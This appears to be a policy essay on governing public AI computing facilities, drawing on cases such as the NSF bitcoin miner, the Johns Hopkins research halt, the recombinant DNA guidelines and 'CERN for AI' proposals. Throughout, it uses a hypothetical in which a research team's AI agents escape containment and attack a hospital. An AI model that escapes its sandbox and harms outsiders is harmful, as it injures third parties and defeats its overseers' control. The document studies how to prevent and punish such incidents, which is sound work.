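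The hardest users for a consortium to discipline are its own members. Empire AI can suspend any user without notice and may tell the project's leader, the user's institution, the police or another agency. But its terms define ethical conduct by the members' own policies, so what counts as a breach could depend on the user's university. Under the *Acceptable Usage Policy* of HEAnet, the network that connects Ireland's universities, only the board can withdraw service from an organisation, after warnings, and only the board can restore it. Requiring a board decision is reasonable before taking a whole university offline, but it is far too slow for stopping one dangerous project. A consortium should let its staff suspend projects and its board decide on membership.

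### The bitcoin miner

The best example of a user who lost more than an account does not involve AI. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *OIG Semiannual Report March 2014* (2014) describes a researcher who mined bitcoin on NSF-funded supercomputers at two universities, using more than $150,000 worth of computing to produce bitcoin worth $8,000 to $10,000. He said he was running tests, but neither university had authorised any, and he may have tried to hide his activity by connecting through a site in Europe.

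He lost access to every NSF-funded supercomputer, and NSF suspended him from federal awards government-wide. Six months later, the inspector general's *OIG Semiannual Report September 2014* (2014) recorded that the investigation had not found enough evidence of criminal intent. The inspector general recommended barring him from federal awards for three years (debarment) and recovering the cost of the computing.

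Each organisation used a power that the others lacked. The universities established how their own machines had been used, the inspector general investigated across both sites, and NSF imposed a penalty that a university could not. A private operator can bar users only from its own facilities. CoinDesk's *US Government Bans Researcher for Supercomputer Bitcoin Mining* (2014) reports that Harvard barred a researcher who had mined dogecoin, another digital currency, from its research computing facilities.

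The bitcoin case is good evidence that the system can punish theft of computing time, but much weaker evidence that it would deal with dangerous research. Investigators could show what the misuse had cost, and the miner had no scientific defence. A researcher whose AI agents escaped would have an approved project and could say that any damage was an accident.

NSF's research misconduct procedures would not help much either. The March 2014 report lists action on 15 earlier misconduct cases, most of them for plagiarism, with penalties such as letters of reprimand and bans on reviewing other people's proposals. Federal policy defines research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Concealing an AI incident, even an attack on a hospital, is none of these, so it would not lead to a misconduct finding.

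NSF can also put pressure on the institution. In a separate case about undisclosed foreign ties, it suspended 14 awards to one university, according to the NSF Office of Inspector General. A university president would take the threat of losing 14 awards more seriously than one student's lost account.

Debarment only works if people check for it. The September 2014 report describes the director of a Massachusetts nonprofit who was already debarred when his organisation received NSF money through another recipient. He had falsely certified that nobody involved was debarred, and NSF debarred both him and the organisation for five years. A company lending computing time to NAIRR might not think to check the government's debarment list.

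### Johns Hopkins and the power to stop everything

In 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old, volunteered for an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University. She inhaled the chemical hexamethonium, became ill, and died on 2 June. Any university that does federally supported research on people must give the government a written promise, called an assurance, to follow its rules. Without one, the research has to stop.

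The rules required Hopkins's own review boards to examine studies before they began and monitor them afterward. The federal Office for Human Research Protections (2001) inspected the university from 16 to 18 July and told it in a letter that neither the researchers nor the board had found published evidence that the chemical could damage lungs, although ordinary database searches would have revealed it. Most new studies that required discussion at a full board meeting did not receive it. At the medical school, minutes did not yet exist for 18 of the previous 21 meetings.

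The researchers had also failed to report a warning sign promptly. The first volunteer to inhale the chemical coughed and was short of breath for eight days, and the researchers gave it to others before the symptoms cleared up. The research team in the hospital case failed in much the same way when it stayed silent.

The office suspended the assurance on 19 July, which stopped federally supported human research at the medical school and several related institutions, except where stopping would harm the participants. PBS's *Research Halt* reported that the suspension covered about 2,400 experiments and 15,000 people. California Healthline's *Johns Hopkins University Ordered to Halt Human Research* reported that Hopkins called the order "unwarranted, unnecessary, paralyzing and precipitous".

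The total halt lasted only days. PBS (2001) reported that the government accepted a plan of correction and let studies it considered non-invasive continue, but required fresh review of riskier ones by the university and the government. The halt's short length suggests that it was too disruptive to keep up. It could still have worked as a threat, because Hopkins had to promise changes before its research could resume.

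There is some evidence that the suspension improved the review process. By October, the Office for Human Research Protections acknowledged substantive corrections and praised the quality of reviews at the hospital where Roche had taken part. It was still worried about the medical school's boards, where the chair seemed to dominate discussion. By March 2002, Hopkins had more boards and more reviewers, according to The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2002). Nobody can say how many injuries these changes prevented.

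The threat alone had not been enough before Roche's death. The office had warned Hopkins about several of the same weaknesses in a private letter in October 2000. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Preserving Public Trust* (2001), the government had also halted research at Duke University's medical center in May 1999, and at seven other centers within a year.

The government had recently made the enforcer more independent. Its predecessor was part of the National Institutes of Health, under the official in charge of the grants. Critics thought this left it too weak to police grant recipients or NIH's own scientists, and the health department moved the work up to the Secretary's level. NSF's programme office for NAIRR is in a similar position to that predecessor, because it would have to punish the users whose numbers help show that its programme is succeeding.

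### Recombinant DNA and local committees

In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. Scientists had worried such experiments might create new diseases, and had voluntarily paused some of them until there were rules. Under the guidelines, each institution sets up a biosafety committee with at least five members, two of whom must have no other connection to the institution. The committee checks the proposed containment before riskier experiments start. Researchers must report serious problems, and the institution must tell NIH immediately about certain exposures in high-containment laboratories.

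The NIH guidelines apply to all of an institution's recombinant DNA work if NIH supports any of it. If a laboratory breaks the rules, NIH can stop funding that project, stop funding similar work across the institution, or require NIH approval before each new project. The last option would suit computing, because a university could keep its access while the sponsor checked its riskier projects one by one.

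NIH has also punished individuals. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without the required approvals. He lost some of his federal funding, faced extra scrutiny of later applications, and resigned as head of a division. NIH could penalize him for work done abroad because he still depended on American grants.

Local committees have been a weaker part of the system. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons, asked hundreds of committees for their minutes and reported that many had hardly met or could not show what they had reviewed. Since June 2025, NIH has required institutions to publish the minutes. A sponsor that asks universities to set up similar committees for AI agents should require them to publish their minutes from the start, leaving out details that would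 help an attacker.

### Do strict conditions drive research away?

Safety conditions can stop good research. NERSC forbids users to introduce malicious software intentionally, a sensible rule that can also get in the way of studying how AI models write it. Arizona's ban on unattended agents also rules out experiments on how they behave. Safety researchers may therefore be the users most likely to break a safety rule on purpose.

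Operators can make exceptions. NERSC's policy allows some restricted data and software with prior written approval, and an operator could similarly approve dangerous experiments in an isolated enclave. Approvals take staff time and delay the research, which is another reason to apply the strictest rules to only a few projects.

Relias Media's *Public says no such thing as too much regulation* reports that critics of the human-research suspensions also objected that halting work at one institution could push studies to places with weaker review. For AI, the obvious destination is a commercial cloud. If a university team moved its agents there, the public operator would lose its logs and its power to stop them, and the hospital would be no safer.

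Many academic teams could not afford to leave a public system over its safety conditions. If a team has 50,000 processor-hours and a cloud company charges $3 an hour, moving would cost $150,000, and most professors would rather accept a logging requirement. Cloud companies also have terms of use and can close accounts, although they have less reason to ask what an experiment is for. Only the richest teams can leave easily, and some of them may be doing the riskiest work.

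A sponsor could stop researchers from avoiding its safety conditions by switching machines if it copied the scope of the DNA guidelines. A university that accepted public computing for AI agents would then have to apply the same conditions to all its work on agents, on any machine. But this would also let NSF regulate a great deal of research that it doesn't fund. The rule would be easier to justify if it covered only agents that can attack other systems.

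It is hard to know how much research strict enforcement has discouraged, because nobody counts the studies that people never propose. *AstralCodexTen IRB history error*, a forum post about review boards, points out that federal enforcement toughened from 1998, before Roche's death, so the Hopkins case alone does not explain the caution that followed. Review boards have since earned a reputation for delaying harmless surveys. A public AI facility could limit the same tendency by publishing how long its safety reviews take and how many projects it refuses.

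### What could happen to the team?

As soon as the hospital calls, the operator should stop the agents and freeze the whole team's accounts, because the operator will not yet know who did what. It should also keep copies of the files and any surviving logs. An agency, a contractor, a nonprofit and a university can all do this on the same day. At NAIRR, the operations center would need to ask the provider to do it.

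The member who opened the connection broke a condition but meant no harm, so suspending their access for a few months and requiring training before restoring it would be proportionate. Those who learned of the attack and said nothing did something worse, because the hospital could have started repairs four days earlier if they had reported it. Excluding them for a year or more would be reasonable, and the professor in charge should face the same penalty if they knew about the attack.

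The operator can then report them. The team's university could discipline a student or a professor under its own procedures, though a tenured professor would be entitled to a long hearing. NSF could end the team's award and consider debarment, which federal rules allow for serious breaches of a public award's terms. The three-year debarment recommended for the bitcoin miner is a rough benchmark, but he misused the machines on purpose. A short debarment would be easier to defend for those who hid the attack than for the person who caused it. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) describes the further step of referring suspected crimes and civil violations to the Justice Department.

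A team that merely stayed silent would be hard to prosecute, but lying in a matter under federal jurisdiction can be a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison. A sponsor could therefore ask each team to sign a short statement with its progress report, confirming that it kept the safety conditions and listing any incidents. This would take honest teams a few minutes, while a team that had hidden an attack would have to disclose it or risk prosecution.

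The terms should also encourage teams to report accidents early by promising lighter treatment. The operator could announce in advance that a team that reports an accident within a day will normally get its access back once it has fixed the problem, and that a team found to have hidden an accident will not.

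## Which arrangement suits which kind of facility?

A promise to treat teams more leniently if they report accidents works as well in a university's terms of use as in a national laboratory's. Other protections depend on who signs the agreement with the government. Since the 1990s, several panels have tried to improve protections by combining types of organization, first for physics and weapons laboratories and lately for AI.

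### A nonprofit board for the national laboratories

In February 1995, a panel of Energy Department advisers led by Robert Galvin of Motorola concluded, after studying ten laboratories for ten months, that "government ownership and operation of these laboratories does not work well". Contractors held the contracts to run the laboratories, but officials made so many of the decisions that the government was effectively running them. The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's *Alternative Futures for the Department of Energy National Laboratories* (1995) reports that some major laboratories had to meet about 30,000 separate requirements and that one audit team had 150 members. After one contractor's employee had a car accident, everyone who drove on laboratory business had to take defensive driving lessons.

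Galvin's panel wanted Congress to hand the laboratories to one or more new nonprofit corporations. The President would appoint the trustees, mainly scientists, engineers and business executives, for staggered terms, and the trustees would choose the chief executive. The Department would become a customer that bought results and left the methods to the laboratories. Outside auditors would check the corporation as they would any other company, and the usual federal and state agencies would regulate it. The government would keep some liabilities from its past work, such as those for nuclear materials, unless the corporation acted in bad faith or with wilful misconduct. The panel split over whether to include the weapons laboratories.

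The panel expected the laboratories to become 20% to 50% more effective. It based this estimate mostly on guesses by people who worked there, which ranged from 10% to 50%, and on its own faith in private management.

Buying results is a sensible way to get research, but it does little to protect outsiders. A customer soon notices a late or useless result, but the hospital in the test case bought nothing from the cluster and has no contract to cancel. The plan left the protection of outsiders to regulators, and the Department gave up on outside regulation four years later. Like Amtrak, a laboratory corporation with trustees appointed by the president might also have counted as part of the government and owed its users the same constitutional rights as an agency does.

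Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary agreed with most of the panel's conclusions, but Butler Derrick, a former congressman on her advisory board, did not. AIP's *Galvin Task Force Issues Report on DOE National Laboratories* (1995) quotes him as saying, "You're dreaming if you think Congress is going to give you $6 billion" and then let the laboratories do what they liked. The Department replied in March that it was "not persuaded" the model would be practical soon or last long. AIP's *DOE Responds to Galvin Report Recommendations* (1995) records that it instead created an internal Laboratory Operating Board of senior officials and private-sector advisers that would meet quarterly. Two years later, in *Fixing the National Laboratory System* in Issues in Science and Technology, the Department's defenders argued that such proposals attacked the wrong problems or were unlikely to succeed, and Congress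 never created the corporation.

### One sponsor or several?

Other panels wanted to spread control across government. In 2006 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, proposed a government corporation for the weapons laboratories, with the Secretary of Defense chairing a board of cabinet-level officials. Congress did not adopt the proposal either.

The National Research Council's *Aligning the Governance Structure of the NNSA Laboratories* (2015) considered the simpler idea of making the Defense and Homeland Security Departments and the intelligence agencies direct sponsors of the weapons laboratories alongside the Energy Department. It concluded that formal joint sponsorship "would create more problems than it would solve". The committee found no evidence that any of these agencies wanted to be a sponsor. They were eager to use the laboratories but not to pay for rebuilding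 them. The committee also knew of no successful federally funded research and development center as large as these laboratories with several sponsors, and it worried that any sponsor, or Congress, could divert that sponsor's share of a joint investment to something else. Each new sponsor would also bring in its own congressional committees.

Researchers at Sandia, one of the laboratories, had recommended making the Energy Department the main sponsor and two other agencies co-sponsors. The committee preferred to keep one sponsor and give the other agencies a formal role as strategic partners through an existing council. That council had seldom met in full and had little contact with the laboratories.

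This is a problem for Stanford's idea of a co-sponsored FFRDC, though the committee was judging billion-dollar weapons laboratories and said little about safety. A single sponsor is easier to hold accountable, but it can wreck a facility on its own, as NSF nearly did in Wyoming.

Cooperative stewardship tries to combine the benefits of single-agency control and partnership. The National Research Council's *Cooperative Stewardship* (1999) proposed it for large shared machines such as synchrotrons, which produce intense X-rays for many experiments at once. One agency, the steward, pays for the core and is the only operating authority. It builds and maintains the machine, sets the user agreements, trains users in safety and decides when to close the facility. Partners, which may be other agencies, companies or private institutions, build and run the experimental stations around the core. A standing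 working group of the agencies settles questions that affect them all.

The committee wanted the core's funding to come from one source because facilities that had shared core costs among several funders found the whole operation at risk whenever one pulled out. It also rejected general user fees, because willingness to pay could replace scientific merit as the way to get time on the machine. A public AI cluster that sold much of its time to companies would have the same problem, and its operator would find it harder to suspend a paying customer.

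The National Academies also found that user agreements differed between facilities under the same steward, sometimes at the same site, and recommended making them simple, uniform and portable. For AI, a portable agreement could also mean that a team barred from one center for hiding an incident would be barred from the others, a use the committee did not have in mind.

The NAIRR Task Force borrowed the steward's role, but the model fits computing less well than physics. A synchrotron's steward controls the beam and can cut it off from every station at once, whereas NAIRR's computers can run without its operations center. To copy the model properly, a sponsor would have to build a core that partners cannot bypass, such as a common login, a shared gateway to the internet and a central store for logs. Cloud companies that donate credits might refuse to route their traffic through it. The sponsor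 could still accept their credits for low-risk work and keep autonomous agents on the machines behind the gateway.

The Energy Department is building the American Science Cloud, which links computers, data and AI models across its laboratories and could serve as such a core. GovCIO Media's *More agencies join Genesis Mission to further AI enabled research* reports that the first funding round gave 342 organisations access. Whether the cloud becomes a safety control or only makes access easier will depend on whether anyone can use it to stop a job at another site.

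### Public laboratories for frontier models

Some proposals would have governments train frontier models, the most capable of their time, instead of only lending computers. Many are described as a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments founded in 1954. A comment under *A CERN for AI is a distraction* reports that the Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, counted 14 proposals and three existing projects with that label. They include a publicly funded rival to companies, an institute that tests models, a way to secure computing for Europe, and a joint project to build frontier models.

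The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, wants a European laboratory with €35 billion over three years and the science of trustworthy AI as its core mission. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), from Oxford, proposes a partnership of countries caught between the United States and China. It cites CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents, although CERN answers to governments and Airbus also answers to shareholders. The plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes a partnership between companies and governments allied to the United States. The paper estimates that by 2030 the largest training run could need tens of millions of advanced chips and five gigawatts of power.

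Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, supports a CERN for AI but concedes that its biggest obstacle is the lack of a detailed plan that suits the incentives of companies and countries (Brundage, *My recent lecture at Berkeley*). *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) offers an institutional blueprint for a European version.

According to Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*, a confederation of European AI laboratories attributes CERN's success to features including a treaty, independence from companies and from any single nation, purely public funding, and a scientific and a political delegate from each member. A treaty would protect a laboratory from a hostile minister better than any of the four American forms. But CERN's treaty also requires it to publish its results and stay out of military work, and both rules would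 be hard to keep at a laboratory whose main product is model weights that governments want to steal.

Europe has just chosen a different mixture. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). It will be a nonprofit laboratory with public computing time and €800 million in private pledges over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts its initial funding at over €1 billion and its start in the second quarter of 2027. That funding is roughly 3% of what the Centre for Future Generations thought necessary, and most of it appears to come from private partners. If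 those partners also choose the directors, the governments will own the computers but won't control how the laboratory uses them.

In the United States, Argonne National Laboratory has invited universities, companies and nonprofits to contribute data and evaluations to Genesis-Science-1, an open model for science. Anyone who downloads an open model's weights can ignore the operator's conditions of use, so the decision to release the model is the last one that matters for safety.

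*A CERN for AI is a distraction* makes the best argument against all of these laboratories, and favors an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy instead. A joint laboratory, however well run, does not make any company's laboratory safer. Governments have shown some interest in inspection. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called in September 2026 for mandatory testing of frontier AI and possibly an international oversight body. But an inspectorate needs people who know how frontier models behave, and a public laboratory is one of the few places outside the companies where they could learn.

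### Three facilities and three choices

An **open academic cluster** serves thousands of researchers, most of whom do harmless work with models that anyone can download. The operator's power over users matters most, because a user's mistake is the most likely cause of an accident. Security comes second, mainly to stop AI agents from getting out, and independence third. Liability is last because the operator can insure against most ordinary losses, though a hospital facing a $50 million bill would rank it higher.

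The best arrangement is a university center that runs government-owned machines under a cooperative agreement, with one agency as steward and a core that partners cannot bypass. The universities already have the engineers, and the agreement gives them some protection against an arbitrary transfer. The strongest objection is that the steward would have few ways to discipline the operator, because it has no fee to cut and could lose the engineers if it dismissed the university. Owning the machines and reviewing the operator every two years would help, but less than a fee would.

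At a **closed site for testing dangerous capabilities**, staff switch off a model's safety filters to find out whether it can help someone make a weapon or break into a power grid. Security comes first. Independence comes second, because the developer will dislike bad results and a government may want to suppress them. Liability ranks above power over users, because commercial insurers may refuse to cover the work, and the few users have all passed background checks.

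An existing national laboratory is the best choice for classified testing of AI models because it already has a government-owned site, a contractor, an indemnity and cleared staff. A new center would spend years building vaults and waiting for clearances. There is a precedent, since Anthropic let the National Nuclear Security Administration test one of its models in a top-secret setting in 2024. The strongest objection is that the Energy Department would be judging the dangers of AI while promoting it through the Genesis Mission. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission to end the same kind of conflict. Another agency, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, should therefore design the tests and receive the raw results directly.

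At a **facility able to train frontier models**, independence matters most, because someone has to be able to halt a training run that ministers and suppliers are waiting for. Security is a close second, since the world's best-funded spies would target the weights. Liability is third, because the damage could be too large for any operator to pay. Power over users comes last, because the main user is the operator itself, and suspending outside researchers would not stop a reckless training run.

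A nonprofit corporation that Congress or a treaty creates for the purpose would suit this best. It could have Galvin's staggered trustees but no seats for suppliers, and the government would own the machines and the weights. A regulator outside the sponsor would have to approve each large training run. The strongest objection is that governments are bad at licensing themselves. The Energy Department's laboratories have escaped most outside regulation for decades, and a government that had spent €35 billion on a model would be under great pressure to approve it. A company might be easier to regulate because it could lose its licence.

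| Facility | Criteria, most important first | Arrangement | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open academic cluster | Power over users, security, independence, liability | University center, cooperative agreement, one steward | Few penalties short of dismissal |
| Closed test site | Security, independence, liability, power over users | Contractor at an existing national laboratory | The sponsor also promotes AI |
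| Frontier training facility | Independence, security, liability, power over users | Nonprofit created by statute or treaty, with a separate regulator | The government would be licensing its own project |

Academic clusters and frontier facilities may not stay distinct. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) reported that the European Union invited bids in July 2026 for seven AI "gigafactories" to train next-generation models. A sponsor that lets outside researchers use such a site would need both the academic cluster's controls on users and the frontier facility's regulator.

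### Terms to put in any agreement

Whatever form a sponsor chooses, it should try to include six terms.

- **Dismissal only for stated cause.** The agreement lists the grounds, including hiding an incident, and the sponsor gives its reasons in writing. This protects an operator that reports bad news.
- **A right to audit.** The sponsor can arrive unannounced, test whether isolated machines really are isolated, and copy logs without asking for them in advance.
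- **Power to stop work.** Both the operator and the sponsor can halt a project at once. The sponsor must explain the order within a few days and say what would end it.
- **A share of liability left with the operator.** The operator pays the first part of any loss from money it could otherwise have kept.
- **Published incident reports.** The operator publishes what happened by a fixed deadline. The sponsor may delay details that would help an attacker but cannot veto the report.
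- **An outside inspector.** Someone who answers to neither party gets records directly from the operator, and a refusal carries a penalty.

The first and third terms could conflict. A sponsor that cannot dismiss an operator without cause might instead keep the operator's projects stopped for a year, so the agreement should require the same grounds for a long stoppage as for a dismissal.

### When the form decides the terms

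The operator's form can still matter to a sponsor with these six terms, because in several cases it ruled a term out. It mattered less at Los Alamos, where the clause on first-degree failures cost the operator most of a year's fee and would have worked against any contractor with a fee.

A procurement contract is a poor way to promise an operator that it will be dismissed only for cause. In the 1950s the Army hired a company to build housing at Fort Polk, Louisiana, then cancelled the project, although the contract had no clause letting the government end it for convenience. In *G. L. Christian & Associates v. United States* (1963), the Court of Claims treated the contract as if it included the clause, because purchasing regulations required it, and the company lost the profit it had expected on the unbuilt houses. A sponsor that omits the clause from a laboratory contract today, without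 formal permission to depart from the regulations, could expect the same result. A cooperative agreement can still omit the clause, as UCAR's did, and limit the grounds for dismissal.

An agency that runs its own cluster cannot bear a share of the liability, because the Judgment Fund pays. Only Congress can change that, as it did in 2002 when it required agencies to repay the Fund in discrimination and whistleblower cases. It could do the same for AI accidents.

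Immunity can make the liability term worthless at a public university. If a Texas center promises to pay the first $500,000 but no court will hear the hospital's claim, the hospital can't enforce the promise. A laboratory on the CERN model would have a similar problem, because international organisations generally have immunity from national courts unless they waive it. The treaty or the host country's agreement would have to include that waiver.

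Fines also depend on the operator's legal form, since a university that takes no fee pays nothing under the cap for nonprofits. Natcast is a more extreme case, because any safety terms in its agreement would have lost force when the Commerce Department declared the agreement void.

Access for an outside inspector is the hardest term to secure by contract. An operator can promise to open its records, but if the government owns them, the sponsor can order the operator to withhold them, as the Energy Department did with the Safety Board. The sponsor can also promise access in the agreement, but neither the inspector nor the public could normally enforce that promise. Only a statute can give the inspector rights against the sponsor.

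A cooperative agreement with a private university or an independently founded nonprofit can include all of the other five terms, as long as state law does not cap what charities pay. That is a good reason to prefer such an operator, but the planned changes to federal award rules could make it about as hard to promise dismissal only for cause in a cooperative agreement as in a contract.
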